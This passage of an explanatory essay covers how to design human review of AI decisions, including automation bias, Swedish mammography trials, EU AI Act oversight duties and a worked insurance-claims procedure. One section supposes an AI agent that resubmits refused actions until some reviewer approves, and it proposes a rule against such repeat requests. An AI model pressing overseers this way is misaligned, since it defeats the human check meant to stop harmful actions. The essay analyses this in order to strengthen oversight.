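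The reason should therefore point to something the reviewer could only know by looking at the material, such as "the delivery note is dated before the order". A sentence is enough. Writing one for each of hundreds of items still takes hours, and people will start to paste in the same sentence, so it may be better to ask for reasons only on a random sample that reviewers can't predict.

Overseers' judgement can also depend on who reads their reasons. In an experiment described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers labelled images with an AI's recommendations. When an evaluator who could affect their future employment could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed it less often and became less accurate. It is sensible to hold people accountable for the quality of their decisions, but if they think that agreeing with the AI looks lazy, they go from relying on it too much to relying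 on it too little.

A ban on repeated requests deals with a different kind of pressure, where an agent keeps asking until someone approves. Suppose a reviewer approves a harmful action 10% of the time. If the agent can ask five times and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one approval is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The same reviewer would remember earlier refusals, so this figure applies best when each request goes to whoever is free. Irritation at being asked again could raise the chance of approval further.

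AHIMA and ACDIS's rule for coders can be adapted so that an agent may ask again after a refusal only if it has new information. The new request should show the earlier refusal, state what has changed, and go to the person who refused. A reworded request or a different command counts as a repeat if it would have the same effect. This rule would sometimes delay good work, because a reviewer who refused by mistake would need another way to reopen the case.

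The ban should apply to people as well. A manager who dislikes a reviewer's decision shouldn't pass the item around until someone approves it, and a reviewer shouldn't keep questioning the AI until it agrees with them. The doctors' trial suggests that the AI would often end up agreeing, and its agreement would be very weak evidence that the reviewer is right. No study described here tests such a ban, so the case for it rests on the arithmetic and the coders' experience.

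### When the AI is the better judge

All of these procedures make it harder for an AI to change a person's mind, which reduces accuracy if the AI is usually right. The German dermatologists, who answered first, would have scored higher by copying the AI. A patient could reasonably object to a procedure that protects the doctor's independence but makes the diagnosis less accurate.

Breast screening provides the best evidence for this objection. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that false alarms did not rise significantly and that the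 number of readings fell by 44%.

The radiologists did not judge the images independently of the AI. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. They could see the score while they read the images, and for scores of 8 and above they could also see marks on the suspicious areas. This procedure found more cancers than the traditional one, in which two people read every image without AI.

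The trial compared two complete procedures, so it doesn't show that the radiologists would have caught the AI's errors. The AI-supported procedure could have done better simply because readers followed the AI to cancers they would otherwise have missed. Readers do miss many cancers that the AI can flag. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the trial's version of the software to Norwegian mammograms. The software gave the top score to 45% of the cancers that came to light only between screenings, after the original readers had cleared the images.

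In the same study, 13% of the cancers detected at screening had a score below 10. Under the Swedish procedure, each woman with one of these cancers would have had one reader instead of two, and that reader would have seen the low score. The trial's overall result can't show how often radiologists overlook a cancer because of a low score. To measure that, researchers would have to compare how radiologists read the same images with and without the score. This is worth testing because radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues became far less accurate when an AI's suggestions were wrong.

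An organisation can also benefit from an accurate AI without showing reviewers its answer. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the radiologists couldn't see the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that examinations above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged them. Replacing one of two radiologists with the AI found at least about as many cancers, with an estimated ratio of 1.04. No trial has compared the two Swedish designs directly, so the blinded one may be less accurate or take more time. But this design suggests that the objection is more a case for giving a good AI its own vote than for letting that vote influence the others.

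On some items, the AI will be so much better than human reviewers that their votes only add mistakes. It would then be more honest to stop routine review of those items and check the AI on a random sample, as long as a rare error wouldn't be catastrophic.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

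Awareness is a modest requirement, and it didn't protect the raters in the fact-checking experiment. A provider could perhaps satisfy this clause with a warning and a training session, though the general duty to make oversight effective arguably demands more. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act offers little operational guidance.

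The article does prescribe a procedure in one case, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and migration uses. The two people check the match independently of each other, but both may still start from the AI's match.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

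### A procedure for 1,000 items a week

The following example, with illustrative numbers, combines most of these measures. An insurer's AI reads 1,000 travel claims a week and proposes paying or refusing each one. A reviewer takes six minutes to decide a claim unaided, and another two to look at the AI's proposal afterwards.

1. The AI finishes its proposals before the reviewers start, and it never sees their answers.
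2. Software picks 100 claims at random for review without AI. It then sets aside the 200 largest of the remaining claims for double review.
3. For the other 700, the reviewer reads the claim, records a decision and a confidence from 1 to 5, and then sees the AI's evidence and proposal in neutral wording. The final decision needs one sentence that refers to something in the claim.
4. Two people decide each of the 200 large claims. One follows step 3, and the other never sees the AI's proposal.
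5. The team leader adds 20 planted errors to the ordinary claims.
6. A senior reviewer settles three kinds of case: large claims on which the two reviewers differ (say 40), unaided decisions that differ from the AI's (20), and claims where a reviewer reversed a first answer that they had rated 4 or 5 (35). Each takes 15 minutes.
7. Nobody decides more than 40 claims a day. Claims above the limit wait until the next day.
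8. The AI may resubmit a refused proposal only with new evidence, and the same reviewer sees it alongside the first refusal.

| Work | Decisions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random claims without AI | 100 | 10.0 |
| Large claims, two reviewers | 400 | 46.7 |
| Other claims, judged first | 700 | 93.3 |
| Planted errors | 20 | 2.7 |
| Total for reviewers | 1,220 | 152.7 |
| Senior reviewer | 95 | 23.8 |

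Six reviewers could make only 1,200 decisions a week within the daily limit, so the insurer needs seven, plus the senior reviewer for about three days. If reviewers saw the AI's proposal at the start and took four minutes per claim, the job would take 67 hours. The independent procedure takes about 110 hours more.

Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how many more errors people catch. Suppose the AI is wrong on 80 claims, and reviewers who see its proposal first catch 40% of its errors, or 32. Suppose they catch 60% without AI, 55% when they judge first and 75% when two people review. The new procedure would then catch about 48. Each extra error caught would take seven hours of work, which is reasonable for a wrongly refused hospital bill but too much for a lost umbrella. The estimate leaves out correct proposals that reviewers wrongly overturn, and it assumes that the senior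 reviewer is always right.

The insurer should replace these catch rates with its own as results come in. The random claims would contain about eight AI errors a week, so a usable baseline would take a couple of months. If reviewers caught no more errors when they judged first than when they saw the proposal first, the insurer could drop judging first and save most of the extra time.

An insurer with only four reviewers could make 800 decisions a week. It should still spend 520 of them on the random claims, the large claims and the planted errors, and use the remaining 280 for ordinary claims. The other 420 ordinary claims would go through on the AI's proposal alone, and the insurer should record them all as unreviewed. If software chose those 420 at random, about 34 of the decisions would be wrong.
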